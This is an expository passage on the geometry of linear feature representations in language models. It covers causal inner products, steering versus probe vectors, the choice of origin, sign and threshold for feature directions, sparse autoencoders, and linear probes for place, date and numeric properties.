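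A network could make the months easier to tell apart by bending the circle into extra dimensions. Olah suspects this is important, and warns that apparent noise around a clean circle may be there to keep neighbouring values apart. Olah wasn't sure how to formalise readability, or whether it belongs in the definition of a linear representation.

### Three notions of a linear concept

Olah's conditions describe how feature vectors combine, but not how to identify the vector for a given concept. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, took three things that researchers already called linear representation and proved how they are related in a language model's final layer.

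At that layer the model has an activation vector λ for the text so far, and a fixed output vector γ for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(λ·γ), so for any two tokens with output vectors γ₁ and γ₀, the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) is λ·(γ₁ − γ₀). A concept, in their sense, is anything about the output that can change on its own, such as male to female. Counterfactual pairs illustrate a concept with words that differ only in that respect, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman".

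The *subspace* notion is the word-vector idea of a constant step. Differences such as γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man) are all positive multiples of one vector, γ_W. Park and colleagues call the set of such multiples a cone, and *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) calls this condition "cone-linearity". Unlike the cone of months, this cone is a single ray.

The *measurement* notion is that a linear probe can predict the concept. This follows from the first notion. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), a positive multiple of λ·γ_W, so γ_W gives the probe's weights. Unlike γ_W, a probe fitted to real text can also pick up accidental correlations. If French texts were mostly about men, for example, it might use signs of French to predict gender.

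The *intervention* notion is that adding some vector λ_W to λ changes the concept W and nothing else. This requires λ_W·γ_W to be positive and λ_W·γ_Z to be zero for every concept Z that can vary independently of W.

The vector that measures a concept can differ from the vector that steers it. Suppose γ_W = (1, 0) measures male to female and γ_Z = (0.6, 0.8) measures English to French. Adding (1, 0) to λ raises the log-odds of the female word by 1, but it also raises those of the French word by 0.6. Adding (0.8, −0.6) instead raises the log-odds of the female word by 0.8 and leaves those of the French word unchanged, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. This steering vector, which changes only gender, is 37 degrees from the measuring vector γ_W.

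These concepts are one-dimensional because they are binary, but several of them can combine into a concept that needs more dimensions. For any word, the step from English to Spanish is the step from English to French plus the step from French to Spanish. Three languages therefore have at most two independent contrasts, which span a plane, and a concept with k values needs up to k − 1 dimensions. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to features with no natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal.

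### What "orthogonal" means when the inner product is a choice

In the example, the measuring and steering vectors would coincide if γ_W and γ_Z were orthogonal. But ordinary angles between output vectors have no guaranteed meaning. Suppose we double the first entry of every output vector and halve the first entry of every activation vector. Every dot product λ·γ stays the same, and so does every probability, but the angle between γ_W and γ_Z shrinks from 53 degrees to 34. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it has the same value for both versions.

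Measuring angles requires an inner product, and the dot product is one option. A more general inner product applies a fixed linear rule M to one of the vectors before taking the dot product with the other. Park and colleagues choose M so that concepts that can vary independently of each other are orthogonal, and call the result a *causal inner product*.

For the two concepts above, one such rule turns (a, b) into (a − 0.75b, −0.75a + 2.125b). It turns γ_W into (1, −0.75), whose dot product with γ_Z is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so gender and language are now orthogonal. The vector (1, −0.75) is also 1.25 times (0.8, −0.6), the steering vector found earlier. Park and colleagues proved that if there are enough freely varying concepts to span the space, applying M to a concept's measuring vector gives its steering vector. In coordinates where the causal inner product is the ordinary dot product, the two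 vectors are the same.

This inner product therefore makes concepts orthogonal by stipulation when they can vary independently, as gender and language can. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian don't have to be orthogonal, because a word can't be both French and Russian.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) treat dimension as separate from linearity in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. An invertible linear map of the activation space sends lines to lines and planes to planes, so a feature that occupies a plane is as linear as one that occupies a line. Such a map generally doesn't preserve right angles, so whether two directions are orthogonal depends on the chosen inner product as well as the representation. They also distinguish a probe, which is a function that takes a vector and returns a number, from a steering vector, which is a displacement. Both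 are lists of numbers of the same length, but a change of coordinates affects them differently, so comparing them by angle requires first choosing an inner product.

### Tests on a real model

To use the causal inner product, Park and colleagues had to estimate M. They assumed that if two concepts can vary freely of each other, knowing the value of one for a random word in the vocabulary tells us little about the value of the other. For example, knowing that a word is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption allows a family of inner products, and they had no principle for choosing among them, so they took the simplest, in which M is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors.

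They tested 27 concepts in the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, including verb forms, plurals, capital cities and translations. For each word pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the left-out pair pointed the same way. For 26 concepts, the pairs aligned with that direction much better than random pairs of words did. The exception was the relation of a thing to its part, as in "bus" and "seats". Some concepts had very few word pairs, with only 11 for male to female and four for pronouns and their possessives.

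The French-to-Spanish vector also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, while the male-to-female vector did not. For steering, they applied M to the male-to-female vector and added a multiple of the result to the activation vector for "Long live the", which changed the top prediction from "king" to "queen". For the prompt "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the strongest steering made "woman" the top prediction, followed by "queen".

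Most pairs of concepts were also nearly orthogonal under the estimated causal inner product. This is the weakest of the results, because in LLaMA-2 most of the freely varying concepts were already nearly orthogonal under the ordinary dot product. In a second model, Gemma-2B, they were nearly orthogonal only under the causal inner product.

Chance would also produce near-orthogonality. The cosine of the angle between two random vectors in n dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.016 in LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports tests of the later work on hierarchical concepts using deliberately unsuitable material. Categories made of random objects were nearly orthogonal, and so were words for joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in roughly opposite directions. Random, untrained output vectors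 produced the same geometry. Applying the inverse covariance adds to the effect because it spreads the vocabulary's vectors out as evenly as possible.

This criticism applies less to the finding that word pairs align. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal, so orthogonality is unsurprising, but alignment is very unlikely to occur by chance.

### Final-layer theory and middle-layer evidence

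The theory covers only concepts that a pair of words can illustrate. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that no pair of tokens corresponds to truthfulness. A pair can also illustrate several concepts. For example, "king" and "queen" differ both in gender and as chess pieces.

More seriously, the proofs depend on the formula that turns λ into probabilities, which applies only to the final layer. Park and colleagues stated that they hadn't addressed intermediate layers, where most interpretability research takes place. Lee and colleagues object to papers that cite these theorems to justify probing or steering in those layers.

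There is also evidence against this. In the studies that Lee and colleagues collect, probes and steering vectors for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse in later ones. Probes for time and place stop improving about halfway through the model. A study of several traits, including truthfulness, got its best results at layer 15 of 28. Clearly nonlinear arrangements, such as a spiral of numbers used in addition, appeared most often at the final layer. Lee and colleagues list the mismatch as an open problem.

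The choice of concepts may be part of the explanation. The final activation vector only has to determine the next token, and whether a review is favourable often has little bearing on that. This could explain why sentiment is easier to recover earlier in the network, but not why it should be represented linearly there.

Later work has tried to extend the geometry beyond the original theorems. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that no single fixed inner product is enough even at the final layer, because the effect of a step on the model's predictions depends on where the step starts. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, apply this idea to earlier layers, measuring a small step by how much it changes the final predictions. Lengths and angles then depend on the layer and the input, so two vectors can be orthogonal for one sentence and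 not for another.

Wang and colleagues used this measure to choose steering vectors, then compared their side effects with those of other methods when each changed the target concept by the same amount. Their vectors had smaller side effects than a plain mean-difference vector by a median factor of 1.4 in GPT-2 Small and 2.2 in Llama-3-8B. They had smaller side effects in about 69% of cases in each model, and the plain vector did as well or better in the rest. All three concepts tested were verb endings, such as "run" to "runs", for which word pairs are easy to find, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same geometry would help with sentiment or truthfulness.

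## Where is zero on a feature's direction, and what does the opposite direction mean?

The dot product of a direction r with an activation vector x gives one number per text. For sentiment, these numbers might rank film reviews from the most hostile to the warmest. A researcher still has to choose separately which number counts as neutral, what a negative number means, and how high the number must be before a review counts as favourable. These choices of origin, sign and threshold can change what an experiment seems to show.

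### Linear and affine scores

The plain dot product r·x is a linear score, and it is always zero when x is the zero vector. An affine score measures from some other reference point x₀:

r·(x − x₀) = r·x − r·x₀.

The last term is the same for every text, so changing x₀ shifts all the scores by the same amount, as switching from kelvin to Celsius does with temperatures. The ranking of the texts and the gaps between their scores stay the same. But some scores may change sign, and any experiment that sets a score to zero may give a different result.

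Suppose hostile reviews average 1 along the sentiment direction and favourable reviews average 3. A neutral score would be 2, halfway between them. A researcher who wants to remove sentiment might subtract the part of x that lies along r, which leaves x − (r·x)r. Every review then scores 0, which is below the hostile average. If later layers read sentiment from this direction, they will respond as if every review were more hostile than a typical hostile one. The researcher might then see gloomy output and wrongly conclude that the model produces gloomy output by default.

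The affine version of the same edit is x − (r·(x − x₀))r. With r·x₀ = 2, it gives every review a score of 2. Even that score is neutral only if texts without sentiment score near 2, which the researcher would have to check by measuring some.

### Why the zero vector is rarely neutral

The choice of origin would matter less if activation vectors were spread evenly around the zero vector. At the final layer, the zero vector would be a strange activation. In the formula that Park and colleagues use for token probabilities, it makes every token in the vocabulary equally likely, which is not a sensible prediction for any ordinary text.

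Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, looked for an offset at other layers by averaging the cosine of the angle between pairs of activation vectors. Vectors spread evenly around zero would give an average near zero. The average was substantially higher in the residual streams of GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. The GPT-2 models also showed an offset, though it was small in the earliest layers of the larger ones. Llama-2 had a much weaker offset.

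An activation vector can be described as αf + b + v, where f represents the behaviour of interest, b is an offset that all texts share, and v is everything else. Averaging over many texts that show the behaviour makes v roughly cancel but leaves αf + b. If b is large compared with αf, the average mostly reflects the offset.

Their test with stories shows how misleading this can be. They averaged GPT-2 XL's activations separately over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, then listed the tokens whose output vectors had the largest dot product with each average. At layer 29, the top five tokens were the same for all three genres: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After they subtracted the average over general training text, the fantasy list included "enchanted" and "magical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "triumph".

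Subtracting the offset also improved steering in a test where vectors were added to GPT-J to make it perform six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15, centring the vectors raised accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7%. But centring didn't help at every layer, and the size of a layer's offset didn't seem to predict how much centring helped, so the offset probably doesn't fully explain the improvement.

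### Choosing a reference point

The table gives the scores of average reviews under four choices of x₀, for a dataset in which 90% of the reviews are hostile.

| Reference point | Position along r | Average hostile review | Average favourable review | Meaning of a zero score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0 | 1 | 3 | Nothing in particular |
| Mean of the hostile reviews | 1 | 0 | 2 | Typical of hostile reviews |
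| Mean of the dataset | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.8 | Typical of this dataset |
| Midpoint of the two class means | 2 | −1 | 1 | Halfway between the classes |

The dataset mean needs no labels, but it depends on the mix of texts. If half the reviews were favourable, the mean would move from 1.2 to 2. It is also slightly wrong as a zero for concepts that most texts lack. If 5% of texts are French with value 2 and the rest have value 0, the mean is 0.1, and every text without French gets a score of −0.1. For these concepts, the mean of the texts without the concept is a better zero.

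Concept erasure, which edits activations so that a classifier can no longer recover a concept, shows why someone might still prefer the dataset mean. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean activation vector. They measure performance with a convex loss, such as squared error or the usual training loss for classifiers. This condition doesn't determine the origin, because moving every review to the same position along r makes the class means equal along r, whether that position is 0, 2 or 50.

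They chose the edit with the smallest average squared change, which keeps the dataset mean where it is. Suppose all reviews lie exactly at their class averages, 1 for hostile and 3 for favourable, and half are favourable. Moving them all to 0 gives an average squared change of (1² + 3²)/2 = 5, while moving them to 2, the mean, gives only 1. When 90% are hostile, the mean is 1.2, and moving them there gives 0.36, while moving them to 2 still gives 1. Moving the reviews to the mean therefore changes them least, but this doesn't make the mean neutral in sentiment.

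The full LEACE formula subtracts the mean, rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in all directions, finds the part that carries the concept, undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result from x. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved that subtracting (r·x)r, with r along the mean difference, achieves the same optimum when the activations already have mean zero and equal variance in every direction. Researchers who use this simpler formula on raw activations are assuming conditions that the measurements of Jorgensen and colleagues contradict.

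Erasure with equal means can also be incomplete. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the ranking of individual scores can still carry information even when every affine score has the same average in both groups. For example, if nine texts in one group score 1 and the tenth scores −9, while every text in the other group scores 0, both groups average 0. But a text chosen at random from the first group outranks one from the second 90% of the time.

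Moving texts from one class to the other doesn't require choosing an origin. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) found that the smallest affine change to texts with a concept that gives them the same average as texts without it is to add the difference between the two class means. In the example, this subtracts 2 from each favourable review, so their average falls from 3 to 1. Any reference point x₀ cancels, because (3 − x₀) − (1 − x₀) = 2. Jorgensen and colleagues suspect that steering methods based on contrasting texts work partly because they remove the shared offset in this way.

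Singh and colleagues also explain why erasing a concept can be the wrong goal. A model that can no longer distinguish toxic text from harmless text may produce more toxic text. Someone who wants harmless output needs to move the activations to the harmless side, rather than to a point where the two are indistinguishable.

The midpoint between two class means is a suitable zero for comparing the classes. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) rescaled the line through the two means so that one was at 1 and the other at −1, using a chat version of Llama-2 and 36 multiple-choice datasets about the behaviour of AI assistants. The examples clustered tightly around 1 and −1 for behaviours that were easy to steer, but the two groups overlapped for the others, so a positive score was weak evidence of an example's group. Averaged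 over the datasets, adding the mean difference made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the test examples, so the sign of a steering vector can be right on average and still be wrong for many individual examples.

A sparse autoencoder learns its own reference points. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the formulas for Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. The decoder bias, a constant vector included in every reconstruction, acts as a zero for the whole activation vector. The constant added to each entry's score sets a separate zero for that entry. The formulas don't require these zeros to agree, and training doesn't have to place the decoder bias at the dataset mean.

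### Three kinds of sign

Once the origin is fixed, the negative side of the line still needs an interpretation, and the right one depends on the concept.

Some concepts are either absent or present to some degree. A text can't be less French than one that contains no French, so if zero means "no French", a negative score has no meaning of its own. A ray starting at zero is therefore enough to represent this kind of concept. A negative score might be noise, interference from other features, or a sign that zero is in the wrong place.

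Other concepts, such as sentiment, have two opposed poles. A hostile review expresses dislike, not just a lack of warmth, so both sides of the sentiment line have content and zero lies somewhere between them. A review that praises the acting and attacks the script could score zero, but so could an indifferent review or a shopping list, so we can't tell mixed sentiment from no sentiment by the score alone.

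A third group consists of contrasts whose positive side is chosen by convention. Park and colleagues code male as 0 and female as 1, and note that the reverse coding would be just as good. It would flip the sign of the concept's vector without changing anything in the model. Treating such a contrast as presence or absence would imply that male words are words without gender, which isn't what the vector represents. At the final layer, this kind of contrast has a natural zero, because the score there is the log-odds of one word over the other. It is zero exactly when the model assigns equal probability to "queen" and "king".

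Confusing these kinds of sign causes trouble when researchers try to turn a concept into its opposite. A common method replaces x with x − 2(r·x)r, which reverses the sign of the score. In the sentiment example, it moves the average favourable review from 3 to −3 and the average hostile one from 1 to −1, so both end up below the original hostile average. Reflecting around the midpoint between the two averages swaps them, as intended. Gaintseva and colleagues derived a version of LEACE that switches concepts by reflecting around the dataset mean. When 90% of the reviews are hostile, this moves the favourable average to −0.6 and the hostile average to 1.4. The hostile average is now the higher of the two, but neither matches the other class's original average.

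They also tested an arbitrary "opposite" by using an image generator, SDXL, to turn horses into motorcycles. An automatic score measured how well the images matched each word. For horse prompts, plain reflection raised the motorcycle score from 49.1 to 69.5. But for motorcycle prompts, reflection lowered the motorcycle score from 70.7 to 52.9 and raised the horse score from 51.8 to 68.3. The LEACE version had the same problem. MidSteer, a method that maps one concept to another without requiring the reverse, raised the motorcycle score for horse prompts to 68.7 and left it at 70.7 for motorcycle prompts. Reflection swaps the two concepts in both directions, even though a motorcycle is the opposite of a horse only because the experimenters paired them.

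### Why opposites take two dictionary entries

In a standard sparse autoencoder, a feature can be absent or present but not negative, because each entry's activation is zero or positive. An entry can add its decoder direction d to the reconstruction but can't subtract it. To reconstruct activation vectors on both sides of the decoder bias along d, the autoencoder needs one entry for d and another for −d.

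Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that requiring non-negative entries splits opposites such as male and female into separate entries. Their autoencoder instead keeps the entries with the largest absolute scores, along with their signs. In sentence pairs that differed only in the words "man" and "woman", one entry was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". In tests on four language models, the signed autoencoder rebuilt activation vectors more accurately than two non-negative types at most of the sparsity levels tested.

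Whether opposites need two entries depends on where zero is. If the decoder bias lies at 2 on the sentiment line, the average hostile review is at −1 relative to the bias and the average favourable review is at 1, so each class needs its own entry. If the bias lies at 1, one entry is enough, with activation 0 for the average hostile review and 2 for the average favourable one.

If training penalises the total activation, which arrangement has the lower penalty depends on how common each class is. When 10% of the reviews are favourable, the single entry has an average activation of 0.2, while the two entries together average 1. When half are favourable, both arrangements average 1. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives more generally, and confirms in experiments, that a variable that is zero for more than half of the inputs should get one entry, while a denser one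 should get two with opposite decoder directions. The number of entries may therefore reflect how often a concept occurs, even if the model stores rare and common concepts in the same way.

Pairs of this kind, called antipodal pairs, occur in practice. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies dense entries, such as those active on more than a tenth of tokens, and uses a score for pairs that approaches 1 only when both the encoder directions and the decoder directions are nearly opposite. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* reports that in earlier experiments, dense entries formed such pairs in non-negative autoencoders but not in signed ones. This suggests that at least some antipodal pairs are a single variable that the non-negativity constraint has split across two entries.

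Opposite directions can also belong to unrelated features. In the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, some features formed opposite pairs only because there were too few dimensions. A search that ignores sign can then match a dictionary entry to the wrong feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compares dictionary entries with features whose true directions are known. The cosine between one entry and a feature had an absolute value of 0.9997, but the entry was never active when that feature was present. It was active on every sample containing the feature with the opposite direction. In the two autoencoders studied, every recovered feature whose matching entry had no causal effect belonged to an opposite pair.

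Evidence from language models suggests that the two sides of a line seldom have opposite meanings that people can name. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) trained signed dictionaries at three places in the middle of each of two language models. With 16,384 entries, these dictionaries rebuilt the activations about as well as non-negative ones with 32,768. In a blinded audit, however, judges could rarely name an opposition between the two sides of an entry, so the reconstruction result doesn't show that most features come in pairs with opposite meanings. One entry, for example, had the phrase "Parent Revolution" on one side and tokens about Murdoch-owned media on the other. Nameable oppositions were just as rare in pairs of nearly opposite entries from an ordinary autoencoder.

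Wieciech and colleagues conclude that using both sides is mainly a way to save space. It doesn't take many pairs to make this worthwhile. Each signed entry needs three extra numbers, compared with the 2,048 that specify its direction, so in their simple count signed entries save space once about 0.3% of features come in opposite pairs. Yet the sign still had a causal role. Changing a single signed entry in either direction moved the model's behaviour two ways, while pairs of supposedly opposite non-negative entries didn't work as such a dial. The sign of an entry can therefore matter to the model even when the two sides don't correspond to any familiar pair of opposites. (A network can also respond in the same way to both signs, so a change of sign doesn't guarantee a change of behaviour.)

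### When does a feature count as on?

A score just above zero may come from interference, so researchers usually need a threshold as well as an origin. For a yes-or-no decision, the two are interchangeable because the condition r·(x − x₀) > θ is the same as r·x > r·x₀ + θ, where only the sum on the right matters. Their separate values matter when the autoencoder also has to estimate how strong the feature is.

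Zhu and colleagues define the common rules. The table applies them to a dictionary whose four entries score 2.0, 1.2, 0.3 and −2.5 on some text.

| Rule | Entry A (2.0) | Entry B (1.2) | Entry C (0.3) | Entry D (−2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, threshold 0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| ReLU, threshold 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
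| AbsTopK, k = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |

ReLU subtracts the threshold from every score that exceeds it, so it also measures strength from the threshold. JumpReLU sets scores below the threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so it can measure strength from zero but switch the entry on at a different point. In Gemma Scope, each entry has its own learned threshold.

Top-k instead keeps the k highest scores. In the example, entry B scores 1.2 and is off only because entry A scores higher. With the same score, it could be on for another text. "On" means that a feature is among the k strongest for that text, so r and x₀ alone can't determine whether it is present.

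Studies often add another threshold when they move from tokens to whole texts. Jørgensen and Hansen matched Gemma Scope entries to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They counted an entry as active on a token if its activation was above zero, and as active on a post if the share of active tokens exceeded a cutoff. They tried cutoffs from 5% to 95% and kept the one that best matched the tag. A different cutoff can change which posts an entry is said to detect without changing its direction.

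Counting every activation above zero assumes that weak activations mean the same as strong ones. Researchers at Anthropic tested part of this assumption by having versions of Claude rate, from 0 to 10, how relevant a feature's supposed concept was to text snippets that activated it. The concept was present in most snippets, but its relevance varied, and the researchers concluded that their loose descriptions of the features didn't fit perfectly. A weak activation may therefore mean that the concept is only slightly present, or that the description is somewhat wrong.

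Establishing what a zero means is harder, because it requires finding texts that contain the concept whether or not the entry responds to them. The Anthropic researchers had Claude search 160,000 snippets for each of several concepts, and counted a feature as detecting the concept if it was active anywhere in a snippet. They found some evidence that several features together represent a broad topic, but weren't sure this explained all the gaps in individual features' responses. A zero in one entry is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent, since the model may be representing it through other entries.

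## What does distance along a direction measure?

Suppose two film reviews score 2 and 4 along a model's sentiment direction, measured from a sensible zero. The higher score may mean that the second review is warmer, or that it is no warmer but easier to classify, in which case the score reflects confidence. The score may also track some quantity, such as the number of stars the reviewer gave. Or the difference may matter only for what the model does next, with a score of 4 making cheerful output more likely than a score of 2.

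### Strength, confidence, quantity and effect

The strength of a review's praise and the model's confidence that it is praise usually rise together, since a rave is easier to recognise than faint praise. To separate them, we could compare a review that clearly calls a film "perfectly decent" with a rave that is missing half its words, so that it might be sarcastic. The rave should score higher along a direction that stores strength, and the mild review should score higher along one that stores confidence.

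A probe trained on yes-or-no labels can't show what distance along the direction measures, because the labels don't record how warm a review is. If the probe is a logistic regression, its score is the log-odds of the label by construction. A score of 2.2 corresponds to a probability of 90% and a score of 4.6 to 99%, so doubling a positive score means a higher predicted probability, whatever the network itself represents.

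Under Olah's scaling condition, from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, distance along a direction measures a feature's strength. The condition would also cover confidence if we counted confidence as a kind of intensity. The circle of weekdays is a possible example, since uncertain cases may lie closer to the centre. But the condition rules out storing a quantity such as a year along one ray. It also implies nothing about output, because it describes how a network stores a feature, not how later layers respond.

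### Places and dates

The best-known evidence that directions can represent quantities comes from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Gurnee and Tegmark ran tens of thousands of names and headlines through the Llama-2 models and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each. They fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude for places, the year of death for historical figures, and the release or publication date for the rest. The table gives R² on examples the probes had not seen, using activations from 60% of the way through the model. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average.

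| Dataset | 7B model, linear | 7B model, nonlinear | 70B model, linear | 70B model, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

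The nonlinear probes did slightly better on some datasets and worse on others, so a linear function recovers about as much as they do.

This doesn't show that the model has a latitude direction. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the model might have only a yes-or-no feature for each country. A probe could then multiply "in France" by 46 and "in Japan" by 36, their approximate latitudes, and add the results. Paris and Marseille would both get 46. Distance along the probe's direction would look like latitude, but the latitudes would come from the probe's training labels, and the model would store only countries.

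To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with a whole country left out, then had them place its towns and landmarks. The error for each place is the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so 0.5 is chance. For the 70B model, leaving out the country raised the average error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to get a missing country's relative position right and its absolute position wrong. Leaving out a century of historical figures hardly mattered, with errors of 0.115 and 0.119. Leaving out a New York borough raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to chance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for learned coordinates, because a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that cut across national borders could produce the same result.

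Later work has weakened the comparison with a map. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in text. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for world places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death. Llama-2 did better, but mostly by getting the country or century right. Within a country or century, every representation ordered the items poorly. Fixed vectors for Wikipedia articles, which are different for Paris in France and Paris in Texas, matched Llama-2-7B on years of death. A large difference along one of these directions therefore probably means a different country or century, but small differences mean much less than an R² near 0.9 suggests.

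*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reproduced the 7B model's score for New York, getting 0.218 where the original was 0.219. It concludes that scores this low can't distinguish a map of the city from clues in the wording of the names.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) has a stronger result for street intersections in Manhattan. A linear readout predicted the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections with an R² of 0.988, compared with 0.534 and 0.474 on an untrained network. Training therefore supplied much of the information, but the paper doesn't show that the model uses these coordinates.

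A linear probe can be accurate even when the activation vectors aren't evenly spaced along a straight line. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) reports that historical dates form curved lines and maps form curved sheets, although linear probes can still read both. For instance, three dates with vectors (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) lie on a curve, but a probe that reads the first coordinate gives exactly 1, 2 and 3. The first two vectors are about 3.2 apart, and the last two are about 5.1 apart. Adding (1, 0) to the first vector gives (2, 1), which this probe would read as the second date, although the second date's vector is (2, 4).

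### Order without equal steps

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) used interventions to test how language models represent quantities. They asked the models for birth years, death years, populations, elevations, latitudes and longitudes, using 1,000 well-known people or places for each property. They recorded the activation vector at each name and the model's answer, correct or not. They then used partial least squares, a form of regression, to find a few directions along which the activations varied with the answers.

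In the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, seven directions together predicted birth years with an R² of 0.91. The other properties reached at least 0.79, except elevation, which reached 0.43. Heinzerling and Inui then added multiples of single directions to the activations and asked the questions again. The unedited model correctly gives Karl Popper's birth year as 1902. The table shows the model's answers after edits along the most orderly of six directions, with edit sizes scaled so that the largest are 1 and −1.

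| Edit | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1880 | 1882 | 1902 | 1902 | 1929 | 1964 | 1968 | 2012 |

The answers never reverse direction, but the steps between them are uneven. The largest edit in one direction adds 110 years, while the largest in the other removes only 22. The jumps are greater for the population of Zittau, a German town. The unedited answer is 40,000, the smallest upward edit gives 10 million, and larger ones give 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the model tends to output numbers that are common in text, such as the populations of China and the world.

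A representation is monotonic if it preserves the order of the values. Equal distances along its direction don't have to correspond to equal differences in value. The model's uneven answers may partly reflect how it turns its activations into words, so they don't prove that the stored values are equally uneven.

Larger edits did not even consistently give larger answers. Rank correlation, which would be 1 if they did, averaged 0.84 for birth years, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Longitude is hard to rank because it wraps around at 180 degrees. Elevation was the hardest property for probes to read but had one of the highest rank correlations, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how the model will respond to edits.

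Edits also changed properties they weren't aimed at. The average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others in the 7B model, and 0.85 and 0.58 in the 13B model. Some of this is reasonable, since a person born later should also die later. But Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the 7B model may use a general scale from small to large for several properties. If so, moving along its "birth year" direction would partly represent a larger number of any kind.

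Edits toward opposite spatial relations can also differ in how often they work. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), edits along spatial directions changed the model's answer as intended in 446 of 600 cases. They always worked for "above", "below" and "left", but only 79% of the time for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". If "in front" and "behind" were opposite ends of one quantity, and the model responded equally to changes either way, the two edits should have worked about equally often.

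### Values that don't scale

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* distinguishes two uses of a direction. In presence coding, a linear classifier detects whether something is true, such as whether a token is the word "cat". In value coding, a linear function w·x + b recovers a number, such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle.

To study value coding, the researchers built a small network that took two of the 1,000 most populous US cities and named the quadrant in which one lay relative to the other, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Subtracting one city's coordinates from the other's gives the answer. A linear probe predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. When the researchers kept only the coordinate directions, the network's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.2%. When they removed only those directions, it fell to 22.4%, about the same as guessing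 among four quadrants. A network that did clock arithmetic showed the same pattern for sines and cosines, with 94.0% accuracy when it had only those values and 3.1% without them.

A stored latitude can satisfy the addition condition, since the network can add its vector to those of other features, but it fails the scaling condition. If a direction stores Rome's latitude as 42, doubling the vector gives 84, which is a different latitude near the North Pole, not a stronger form of the same one. Zero means the equator, not that latitude is absent. The 2022 formula still works if its values can be any numbers, but those numbers no longer measure how strongly a feature is present.

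A sine stored on its own has the same problem, but storing the cosine as well can avoid it. An angle of 30 degrees has the coordinates (0.87, 0.5), and doubling both gives (1.73, 1), which is still at 30 degrees. This is the same value at twice the intensity if later layers respond only to the angle, but if they use the coordinates separately, the pair is impossible because a cosine can't exceed 1. Whether a circle satisfies Olah's condition therefore depends partly on how later layers use the coordinates.

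If a network stores places as coordinates on a flat map, it can't represent intensity by scaling them, because that changes the place. Doubling Rome's coordinates, (42, 12), gives (84, 24), which is in the Arctic Ocean. The network could add a third coordinate for intensity, storing Rome as (42, 12, 1) and a doubled Rome as (84, 24, 2), but later layers would have to divide by the third coordinate to recover the place, which a linear readout can't do.

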